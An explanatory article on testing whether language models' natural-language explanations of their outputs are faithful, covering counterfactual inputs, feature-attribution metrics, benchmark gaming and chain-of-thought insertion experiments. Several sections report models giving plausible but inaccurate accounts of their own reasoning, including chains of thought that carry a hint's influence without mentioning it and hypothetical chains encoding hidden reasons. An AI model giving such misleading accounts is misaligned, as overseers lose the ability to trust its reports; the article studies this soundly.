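# How to evaluate the faithfulness of natural-language explanations of model behaviour

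## What a natural-language explanation says about a model, and what makes it faithful

A natural-language explanation of a language model's behaviour gives, in ordinary words, the reason for one of the model's outputs. Doctors, auditors and engineers read such explanations to find out what an output depended on, which the output alone does not show. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes how the model reached the output.

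*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model reads short profiles of two patients and judges whether each has heart disease. The profiles list details such as sex, type of chest pain, cholesterol, blood pressure and age band, and the two differ only in age. The model gives opposite answers. If it would give the same answers on a second run, the difference in age must have changed its judgement. When the model explains its answer by mentioning the patient's age, the explanation therefore contains true information about the model. An explanation that mentions only chest pain and cholesterol, which are the same for both patients, omits the factor that changed the answer, even if it seems sound to a cardiologist.

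The second profile is a counterfactual input, a changed version of an input used to see whether the output changes too. Counterfactual inputs show what an output depends on without anyone having to inspect the model's internals, and many tests of faithfulness use them. One limit is that an explanation listing every field of the profile would also mention age, but the reader would learn almost nothing from it about which fields mattered. Another is that changing an input, for example by inserting a random word into a sentence, may make it out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training, and the model may respond erratically. Mayne and colleagues therefore took their pairs from existing datasets, including data on patients.

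### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds that a plausible explanation seems logical to its audience whether or not it is correct. Oana-Maria Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), distinguishes a third property, correctness, which is whether the explanation gives a valid argument for solving the task, regardless of what the model did.

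In practice, an explanation can have some of these three properties without the others. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an arithmetic example in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Asked how it worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. When the researchers traced the computation inside the model, they found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and one determining its last digit. Claude's explanation was plausible and described a correct way to add, but it did not describe what the model did.

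*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) contains an example of the opposite mismatch. It uses knowledge editing to make a model treat a chosen statement as true, such as "Berlin is the capital of France." When asked whether Paris is the capital, the edited model should answer "No, because Berlin is the capital of France." This explanation is factually false, but it is faithful to the model if the edit worked.

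A plausible explanation can also fail to predict what the model does in a similar case. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model did nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, again killing the men. A reader relying on the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that the model would do nothing in the second case.

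Faithful explanations that nobody would find convincing are harder to find. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) reproduces a case that hints at what one would look like. A model had to judge whether "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. It chose option (B), "plausible", saying that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options were swapped, it chose (B) again, which was now "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throws. If the option's position drove both answers, the faithful explanation was that the model chose (B) because it came second.

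Agarwal and colleagues argue that the way developers build language models favours plausibility. The models learn from a vast body of human writing and then from human feedback, so they produce reasoning that follows the patterns people expect. Demand for user-friendly products also favours plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. How much faithfulness matters depends on the use. A student who wants to see how to solve 2x + 5 = 15 needs a sensible derivation and may not care whether the model followed it, but a doctor deciding whether to accept a model's diagnosis needs to know what the model based it on. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge reading a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the judge will take it for the model's actual reasoning.

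An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would find the answers with highlighted content words more convincing and so would make better decisions with the system, even though none of the highlights would explain how the model reached its answer.

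Researchers also disagree about how closely a faithful explanation must match the model's internal mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model yield the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the model's internal mechanism. Claude's account of carrying the 1 falls between the two because it yields the right sum wherever the model does, but by steps the model did not take. The account does well by the standard of Mayne and colleagues, who hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, but it fails Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which concerns the model's process.

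### Where explanatory text comes from

Most explanations that users see are self-explanations, meaning the same model writes both the answer and the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the two orders in which a model can generate them. For a post-hoc explanation, the model first draws the output y from p(y | x), its probabilities for outputs given the input x, and then draws the explanation e from p(e | x, y). For a chain of thought, it first draws e from p(e | x) and then y from p(y | x, e).

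A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, so it cannot have caused the answer and is at best an accurate report. A chain of thought is available to the model while it produces the answer, so it can be part of the process it describes, though it isn't always. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude computed the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude's explanation sometimes described a calculation that they could find no trace of inside the model.

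Decoded explanations come from the model's internal state. As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and position. An activation carries information about the computation so far, but the numbers mean nothing to a person looking at them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the word "reader" for any method that turns an activation into text. One kind is the activation oracle, a retrained version of the model that takes an activation and a question about it and writes an answer. Another is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Its first half turns an activation into a short English description, and its second half tries to rebuild the activation from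 that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

That reward does not require the description to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the score compares vectors (lists of numbers) and never checks a claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves report confabulations, which are confident statements that nothing in the model or its input supports. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. A decoded explanation also concerns the model's state at a single point, so it explains the output only if separate evidence shows that the output depended on that state.

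Synthetic explanations are texts that an experimenter or another program writes to give a reason for a model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an older kind, in which a separate text generator learns from explanations written by people. Its explanations are likely to be plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava wrote theirs to check tests of faithfulness, which requires texts whose faithfulness they have grounds to know in advance. Because an edited model's own explanation does not always mention the edited fact, they wrote sentences that reflect the changed fact, such as "Paris is a city in France, as Athens is a city in Greece" for a model that no longer treats Paris as the capital.

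The drawback is that the model might never have written such a sentence. Perplexity is a rough measure of how unlikely a text is under the model. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before it. A text's perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10; if one in two, it is 2. Lower values mean that the model assigns the text's tokens higher probabilities on average. Perplexity doesn't measure truth, and a fluent falsehood can easily have lower perplexity than an awkward but accurate sentence.

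In Zaman and Srivastava's notation, which covers all these texts, a faithfulness measure is a function F(x, y, e, M) that assigns a number to explanation e of output y on input x by model M, with higher numbers for more faithful explanations. In the opening case, x is the patient's profile, y is the verdict on heart disease, and e is the sentence that does or does not mention age. M includes both the model's weights and its instructions, so the same network with a different prompt is a different M, and an explanation may be faithful to one but not the other. Under this definition, e can come from any source, but a particular measure may not give a sensible number when M would never have written e.

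### Why no one can look up the true reason

Measuring F would be a simple comparison if the model's true reason were on record, but people cannot supply that reason. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to mark an explanation right or wrong would not need the explanation, and asking annotators for their opinion measures plausibility. Reference explanations written by experts are no better, since they describe how someone ought to do the task, and a model may reach the same conclusion by different reasoning, as Ambsdorf (2022) notes in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*.

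Looking inside the model helps only partly. Anthropic said in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it showed might be an artefact of the tools. It also said that people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. Many models are also proprietary, so outside researchers cannot look inside them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a related difficulty when they used decoded text to find out whether a model believed it was being tested. They could not observe the model's beliefs directly, so they constructed inputs that looked more or less like tests and checked that their measurements rose and fell accordingly.

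Other tests are also indirect. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that existing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. They check whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Parcalabescu and Frank compare this to a long police interrogation, in which a story may have held up only because nobody has yet asked the question that would expose a contradiction. They also don't think that inspecting the model's internals would settle everything, because it is unclear how far the parameters behind the answer and the explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

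Camburu shows that for some models and inputs, more than one explanation in terms of input features is true. For example, if a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for the model to produce a positive verdict, an explanation that cites either word is accurate. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues for a unique internal explanation that researchers can try to extract. Both claims can be right, because a few sentences of English can only summarize a mechanism, and one mechanism can have many accurate short summaries.

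### Three assumptions beneath the tests

We don't have a model's true reason to compare an explanation against, so a faithfulness test has to rely on some assumption about how reasoning shows up in behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests that existed in 2020 and found three such assumptions. They described these assumptions without defending them, and all three are open to doubt for language models.

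The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, if two models make the same prediction for every heart patient, a method that explains one by age and the other by cholesterol is unfaithful. It also follows that an explanation is unfaithful if someone who applies it reaches different decisions from the model's. The assumption looks doubtful, because a pocket calculator and Claude can compute the same sum by quite different processes.

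Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If two patients differ by a single point of blood pressure and get the same prediction, their explanations should be much alike, so a method that cites age for one and chest pain for the other has failed. Jacovi and Goldberg regard this test as better suited to disproving a method's faithfulness than to proving it, since one bad pair is enough to disprove it, but proof would require checking a vast number of inputs.

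The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It underlies feature attributions, which score each part of the input by a fixed rule. If the scores for "The movie was boring but visually ok" identify "boring" as the reason for a negative prediction, then deleting that word should change the prediction. Independence is a strong assumption for language because words can change each other's effect, as "not" and "boring" do in "not boring".

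Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to look for counterexamples, and a single one was enough to call a method "unfaithful". Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and they called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable only within one neighbourhood of similar inputs. A numerical F can express these degrees, though most of the tests that Parcalabescu and Frank compared return only a pass or a fail.

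## How feature attributions are tested, and why the tests do not carry over to text

The linearity assumption matters most for feature attributions. An attribution method computes a list of scores from the model's outputs or internal calculations, and anyone who applies it to the same model and input gets the same list, apart from small approximation errors. A language model, by contrast, may write different sentences each time it explains itself.

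### Scores fixed by a rule

The Shapley value is one such rule. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Suppose a model reads a film review and outputs the probability that the review is positive, and only the words "gripping" and "funny" affect the output. The output is 0.2 with neither word, 0.5 with "gripping" alone, 0.4 with "funny" alone and 0.9 with both.

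If A joins first, it raises the output by 0.3, and B then adds 0.4. If B joins first, it adds 0.2, and A then adds 0.5. A word's Shapley value is its average gain over the two orders, so A gets (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4 and B gets (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. The scores sum to 0.7, the whole change from 0.2 to 0.9. With more words, the average covers every possible order. The number of orders grows so fast that programs usually estimate the average from a sample of them.

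Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this rule to machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The scores, added to the output with no features present, equal the model's actual output.
- A feature that is absent gets a score of zero.
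- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

The proof starts from a table of outputs like the four numbers above, but the experimenter has to decide how to obtain them. For "B alone", the experimenter could delete "gripping", replace it with a neutral word, or average over many possible replacements, and each choice may give a number other than 0.4. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't specify which method to use and that the choice affects the result.

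Other rules use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input value changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. Its scores also sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness.

### Deleting the words that score highest

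If an attribution has found the words that mattered, deleting them should change the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models, turned this idea into two measures. Let m be the model's probability for the answer it gave on the full input x, and let r be the words with the highest scores. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

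sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means removing the words lowered the model's confidence, and low sufficiency means the words alone were enough to keep most of it. In the film review, an explanation that names A has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. For one that names B, the values are 0.4 and 0.5. A does better on both measures, which agrees with its higher Shapley value. An explanation that names both words does better still, with 0.7 and 0, simply because it leaves nothing out. To test a whole ranking of words, DeYoung and colleagues compute each measure for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average the results.

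A comprehensiveness of 0.5 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because deleting almost any words lowers the model's confidence somewhat. DeYoung and colleagues therefore ran the same measures on randomly assigned word scores. On film reviews, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.129 for attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input, scored 0.187. On a fact-checking task, attention weights scored 0.037 and random scores 0.034, so attention was barely better than chance at identifying the words the model needed.

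Random scores work as a control because any list with one number per word is a well-formed attribution. The deletion measures use only how the scores rank the words, so they can process a random list just as they process a computed one. A single random list can be right by luck, and in the two-word review it ranks A first half the time. But the results over many random lists show how well a list does when it is made without any information from the model.

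Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used the same control to test the measures themselves. They paired the output of a real attribution method with random scores and counted how often each of six measures gave the real one the better score, which they called the measure's diagnosticity. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were more diagnostic and quicker to compute than the other four. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reported less encouraging results. A normalized version of comprehensiveness gave the real attribution the better score in only 39% of cases on average, and a softened version did so in 53%.

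Experimenters can also check a single explanation against random sets of words. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only the explanation's words, "gorgeous" and "seductive", left, the probability is 0.72, and with no text at all it is 0.50. The two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. The experimenter then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. If the explanation scores higher than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

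### What a sentence lacks

Suppose the model instead explains its verdict on the film review by writing, "The review is positive because the writer sounds delighted." No rule determines what this sentence should say. A researcher can recompute a Shapley value to check it for errors, but generating the sentence again can show only that the model tends to write it.

The sentence also doesn't specify which part of the input to delete. An experimenter must choose which words of the review make the writer sound delighted, and a poor result may be due to that choice. Some explanations are easier to test because they refer to a specific part of the input, as "the patient's age" refers to one field of a profile. But when GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not taking active measures, an experimenter could not have removed the principle by deleting any word in the dilemma. CC-SHAP, a measure by Parcalabescu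 and Frank, avoids this problem by computing attributions for both the answer and the explanation and comparing them.

Deleting words from the explanation is a different experiment, and it can't change the answer if the model wrote the explanation after answering. An experimenter can, however, remove steps from a chain of thought before the model answers, and Basu and Chakraborty have begun to apply their comparison with random sets to such steps.

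Text has no obvious counterpart to random scores either. Zaman and Srivastava observe that random text cannot serve as a meaningful explanation and does not ensure unfaithfulness in any coherent way. A string such as "lamp seven under the" makes no claim about the model, so it cannot be a true or false account of the model's reasons. If a measure scores a real sentence above this string, the difference may reflect only that the sentence is proper English. A sentence borrowed from another review would make a claim, but that claim might also hold for this review. This is why Zaman and Srivastava turned to knowledge editing.

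*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) objects more broadly to using deletion tests on self-explanations. It argues that the three assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg identified fail for large language models. The same model can answer the same question differently on two runs, which undermines the link between predictions and reasoning. Removing a comma can change an answer, so inputs that look similar to a person may not be similar for the model. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing sentiment has been deleted, because it relies on what it learned in training.

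These difficulties are real, but they concern the model and would affect a test of attributions for the same model just as much. In the case of the missing sentiment words, Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept that if an explanation cites those words and the prediction stays the same without them, this can count as evidence against the explanation.

### Deletion makes strange inputs

Attributions identify input features that can be deleted, but the deletion itself can make the test unreliable. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still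 contained most of the information needed for the task. The first classifier failed mainly because the damaged photographs were out-of-distribution.

A model's confidence may drop after features are deleted only because the input no longer resembles the training data. Hooker and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features at the top. Deleting features in that order without retraining the model still reduced accuracy quickly, as it would if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model after each deletion, accuracy held steady until they began deleting the informative features.

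They proposed retraining as the remedy and called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". On it, the basic attribution methods they tried, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than random scores. Two methods that combine attributions from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

ROAR, however, tests a retrained network instead of the one that needed explaining, and the retrained network can learn to use a redundant feature that the original did not use. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent" and one is removed, the retrained network can learn to rely on the other. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the test persistently favours blurry attributions.

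Because the test inputs are unlike ordinary text, a developer can also raise the scores without improving any explanation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to recognize whether a text was whole, contained only the highlighted words, or had those words removed. They wrapped it around an existing model so that whole texts still went to the original model, while the other two kinds received extreme probabilities. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89 with no change in the model's accuracy. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the wrapper. An ordinary model has no such detector, but the experiment shows that the measures depend on behaviour that is irrelevant to how the model treats real reviews.

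How the input is damaged also matters for language models. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, either deleting the unhighlighted words or replacing them with words from other texts. For one Llama model on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, so the same attribution passed one test and failed the other. For a Qwen model on the same task, both rates were about 77%, which is much better evidence that the attribution identified something the model used.

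Of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method tested under deletion, 18 did worse than random words. Most of those 18 still beat random words 40 to 50% of the time, so many of the attributions were closer to useless than to systematically misleading. This is still a problem for Chan and colleagues' test of faithfulness measures, which assumes that a real method's output is very likely to be more faithful than random scores. If that assumption often fails, a measure that rates random scores as more faithful may sometimes be right.

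Different measures can also disagree about the same attributions. Chan and colleagues compared four methods on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME last and another method first. A second measure counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the model's prediction changes, and it reversed those two rankings. The other two methods kept their places.

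Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, studied the problem in graph neural networks, which process items joined by links. An explanation here is the part of the graph that supposedly produced the prediction, and the test alters the rest. When the researchers replaced the rest with material from another graph, the explanations from a network called LECI scored 81 and those from one called GSAT scored 78. When they only removed some links from the rest, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversal alone is weak evidence. The researchers' stronger evidence is a proof that, for some models and graphs, changing the permitted alterations can move a score across its entire range.

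They also found that common measures of whether an explanation is necessary do not account for irrelevant links added to it. When the explanation grew from the top 30% of links to the top 90%, one such measure rose only from 18 to 21, while their own version, which deletes a fixed number of links, fell from 54 to 34. For a class of networks that keep every difference between inputs, Azzolin and colleagues proved that the only perfectly faithful explanation of a prediction about a whole graph is the whole graph. A reader cannot learn from that explanation what mattered, just as they could not from one that lists every field of a patient's profile.

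### Scores that obey the rule and still mislead

Attribution scores can follow a rule exactly without describing the model, and some rules produce pictures that hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the highlights before and after. The highlights from plain gradients changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, stayed the same even after all the learned weights had been replaced.

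In another check, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize its examples. Guided Backprop's highlights changed but still covered parts of the picture that a person would find sensible. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures. They concluded that looking at the highlights is a poor way to judge them. Failing these checks rules a method out for tasks such as debugging, but passing shows only that the scores depend on the model in some way. The checks would reveal little about a self-explanation, because the network itself generates the text, and random weights would destroy that text along with the behaviour it describes.

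Shapley values depend on the model, but quite different models can have the same values. Three sets of outputs for the film review show this, the first being the original example.

| How the model uses the words | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words strengthen each other | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Each word adds a fixed amount | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
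| Either word is nearly enough | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Deleting A lowers the output to 0.4 in the first model, 0.5 in the second and 0.8 in the third. A reader cannot predict which will happen from the scores 0.4 and 0.3 alone. Text can convey a fact about the model that a list of single-word scores cannot, such as "Either word would have been nearly enough."

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear means that when features don't interact, each gets the score it would have on its own. If a lender's model uses only income, the baseline is 20,000 and an applicant earns 40,000, completeness forces the score for income to equal the difference between the model's outputs at those two incomes. If the outputs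 are equal, the score is zero, even if earning 41,000 would have won the loan. The score compares the applicant with the baseline, so it may not show the effect of a small change in income, which is what the applicant wants to know.

In the theorem, the user chooses between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores, the guaranteed rates of being right under each hypothesis sum to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin. The proof takes any behaviour near the applicant and any desired score, and constructs a model that has both by adjusting its behaviour elsewhere.

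This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to simple linear models. It also assumes continuous features, so it does not cover the presence or absence of a word, although the table above shows a similar difficulty. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training avoids the bad cases by training networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

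*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores for groups of features. Group scores would help with the film review, where a score for the pair could reflect that the two words strengthen each other.

When a model writes text, it can be unclear even what an attribution score explains. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, considers a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When it predicts "noir", its input includes both the English sentence and the French words it has already written. The French words help to predict that an adjective comes next, but the model chooses "noir" because of "black". In an experiment with 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution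 and the question received 25%. These scores explain only the choice of the next word, so they do not show that the question hardly mattered.

Nguyen also found that the completeness rule can fail in practice. The model in the experiment sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and this routing changed along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, so the scores did not add up as the rule requires. Holding the routing fixed reduced the error substantially. Completeness and deletion tests could also disagree, so scores that add up correctly may still be highest for the wrong words.

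Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the user's question and answering it directly by running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether a 5% change in ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears, moves the output by more than 1%. For a model whose output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. The procedure needs no attribution, and it can also check a sentence that makes a definite claim, such as that the applicant would have got the loan with a higher income.

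## Whether only explanations the model could produce can be tested

Whether only explanations the model could produce can be tested depends on the kind of test and on what it means for a model to be able to produce an explanation. If an explanation claims that a higher income would have got a loan approved, an experimenter can check it by rerunning the lender's model with a higher income, whether that model, another model or the experimenter wrote the explanation. Other tests insert the explanation into the model's own reasoning and record how the model continues. In those tests, it can matter a great deal whether the model might have written the text itself.

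### Writing, decoding and understanding

Three conditions are easy to confuse: the model is likely to write a given text, researchers can decode the text from the model's activations, and the model understands the text when someone else supplies it. A text can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, and none of them makes it true.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Some prompts included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted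 answer without mentioning the hint.

For these questions, the sentence "The professor's opinion made the model more likely to choose (B)" is true. The model did not write it in any of the 40 chains, though it could presumably understand it. The experiment did not test whether a reader program could decode the sentence from the activations.

The words "more likely" matter because the experiment shows a tendency of the model, but not the reason for any particular answer. If a hint raises the share of (B) answers from 20% to 30% and never steers the model away from (B), then 20 of every 30 (B) answers given with the hint would have been (B) without it.

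A model can be more or less likely to write a given explanation. Because explanations vary between runs, Herrewijnen and colleagues advise against treating a single run as definitive. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava found that models mentioned hints much more often when given more computation for answering. Someone who claims that a model would not write an explanation may therefore know only that it didn't in the few attempts they checked.

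A language model's policy is the rule by which it picks each next token given the text so far. Macar and colleagues call an inserted text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the chain of thought up to that point, and off-policy if not. A sentence that the model wrote in one chain may therefore be off-policy in another. It doesn't matter who wrote the text, because the model has no record of who put the words in its context. If a researcher typed exactly the sentence that the model was about to write, the model would continue in the same way.

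Decoding has a different problem, because it can find information in the activations that doesn't affect the output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found patterns in a Llama model's activations that tracked how uncertain its next prediction was. The patterns were easy to decode, but pushing the activations along them barely changed the model's uncertainty.

Models can also understand statements that they would not make. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains of thought from nine reasoning models, changed a step in each, and had the model continue. In a puzzle about a two-digit number, they inserted a false claim about multiplying such numbers by 9. The model wrote that this was "not quite right" and went back to the condition in the puzzle. When they inserted a correct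 step from another model, the original model checked the step and accepted it.

### The restrictive case

One argument for testing only explanations a model could produce is that its reaction to other text may reveal little about how it normally reasons. The blogger nostalgebraist illustrates this with an imaginary psychology experiment in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. The experimenter asks you which language most people speak in Paris, then switches on a machine that controls your voice. The machine makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then makes you start answering the question. It switches off just before the last word of the answer, which you have to supply.

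If you say "French", you contradict the reasoning attributed to you, and the experimenter concludes that it was not your real reasoning. But you would never have given that reasoning. A model that corrects an inserted falsehood is in the same position, and some tests would count its correct answer as evidence of unfaithfulness. If the test also forces an immediate answer, the model's output cannot show that it is disregarding the mistake.

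There is experimental evidence that unexpected text affects models apart from what it says. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. Five chat models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts, in the same chat format. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 for models with about 70 billion parameters and almost zero for those with about 2 billion.

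Part of the explanation is surprise. A token's surprise, S, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The researchers held a context fixed, added one more or less likely token and measured the change in entropy, ΔH. The results roughly fitted a line:

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

Here a and β are constants estimated from the data. A token that is more surprising than expected makes the model's next prediction less certain. The researchers could also raise the entropy of that prediction directly, by pushing the model's activations towards the patterns that follow surprising tokens. A test that inserts an explanation and then measures the model's confidence could therefore pick up the effect of surprising tokens as well as any effect of the reason given.

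Style can have an effect too. von Recum and colleagues had a language model rephrase the chains of thought while preserving their meaning. This lowered the rate of correct answers more consistently than any of their other changes, including inserting false facts. The rephrased chains expressed less doubt, and the reasoning models continued with the same assurance. About 8% of the sentences that followed a rephrased passage expressed doubt, compared with about 15% of sentences in unedited chains. After most other insertions, doubt rose sharply and returned to normal within about five sentences.

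When the researchers inserted the opening of an unrelated train of thought early in a logic problem, adding the word "Wait" straight after it helped the models recover, raising the share of problems they solved in at least five of eight attempts by 20.5 percentage points. "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the outcome of an insertion can depend on whether the inserted text happens to make the model stop and check.

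Another argument for the restrictive view is that a sentence the model never wrote or read cannot have helped to produce its answer, and neither can a post-hoc explanation. If being faithful means being one of the steps that led to the answer, only text that existed before the answer can be faithful.

### The permissive case

The opposing view is that an explanation is a claim about the model that is true or false no matter who wrote it. Zaman and Srivastava's notation already allows this view. Mayne and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness (whether a text describes the reasoning process) from causal faithfulness (whether the text was important for reaching the answer), and they choose to study the first. They expect that as models improve, more reasoning will happen within a single pass through the network, without being written down, so fewer explanations will have played any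 part in the answer.

As nostalgebraist argues, an answer's dependence on the chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for the chain to describe the model's reasoning. On an easy question, the model may know the answer before it writes anything, so that the chain and the answer both report the same earlier process. Deleting the chain would then leave the answer unchanged, even if the chain is accurate. Conversely, a chain might openly give one reason for an answer while its choice of words encodes a different, hidden one. The answer would depend on the chain, but the chain would mislead readers about why the model gave that answer.

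The hint experiment is a real case of text that influences an answer but omits a reason for it. Macar and colleagues took the opening sentences of a chain written with the hint, placed them after the same question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they transplanted more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual. The sentences therefore carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint, which Macar and colleagues call "nudged reasoning". They also found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains, so a hint may make the model reconsider less.

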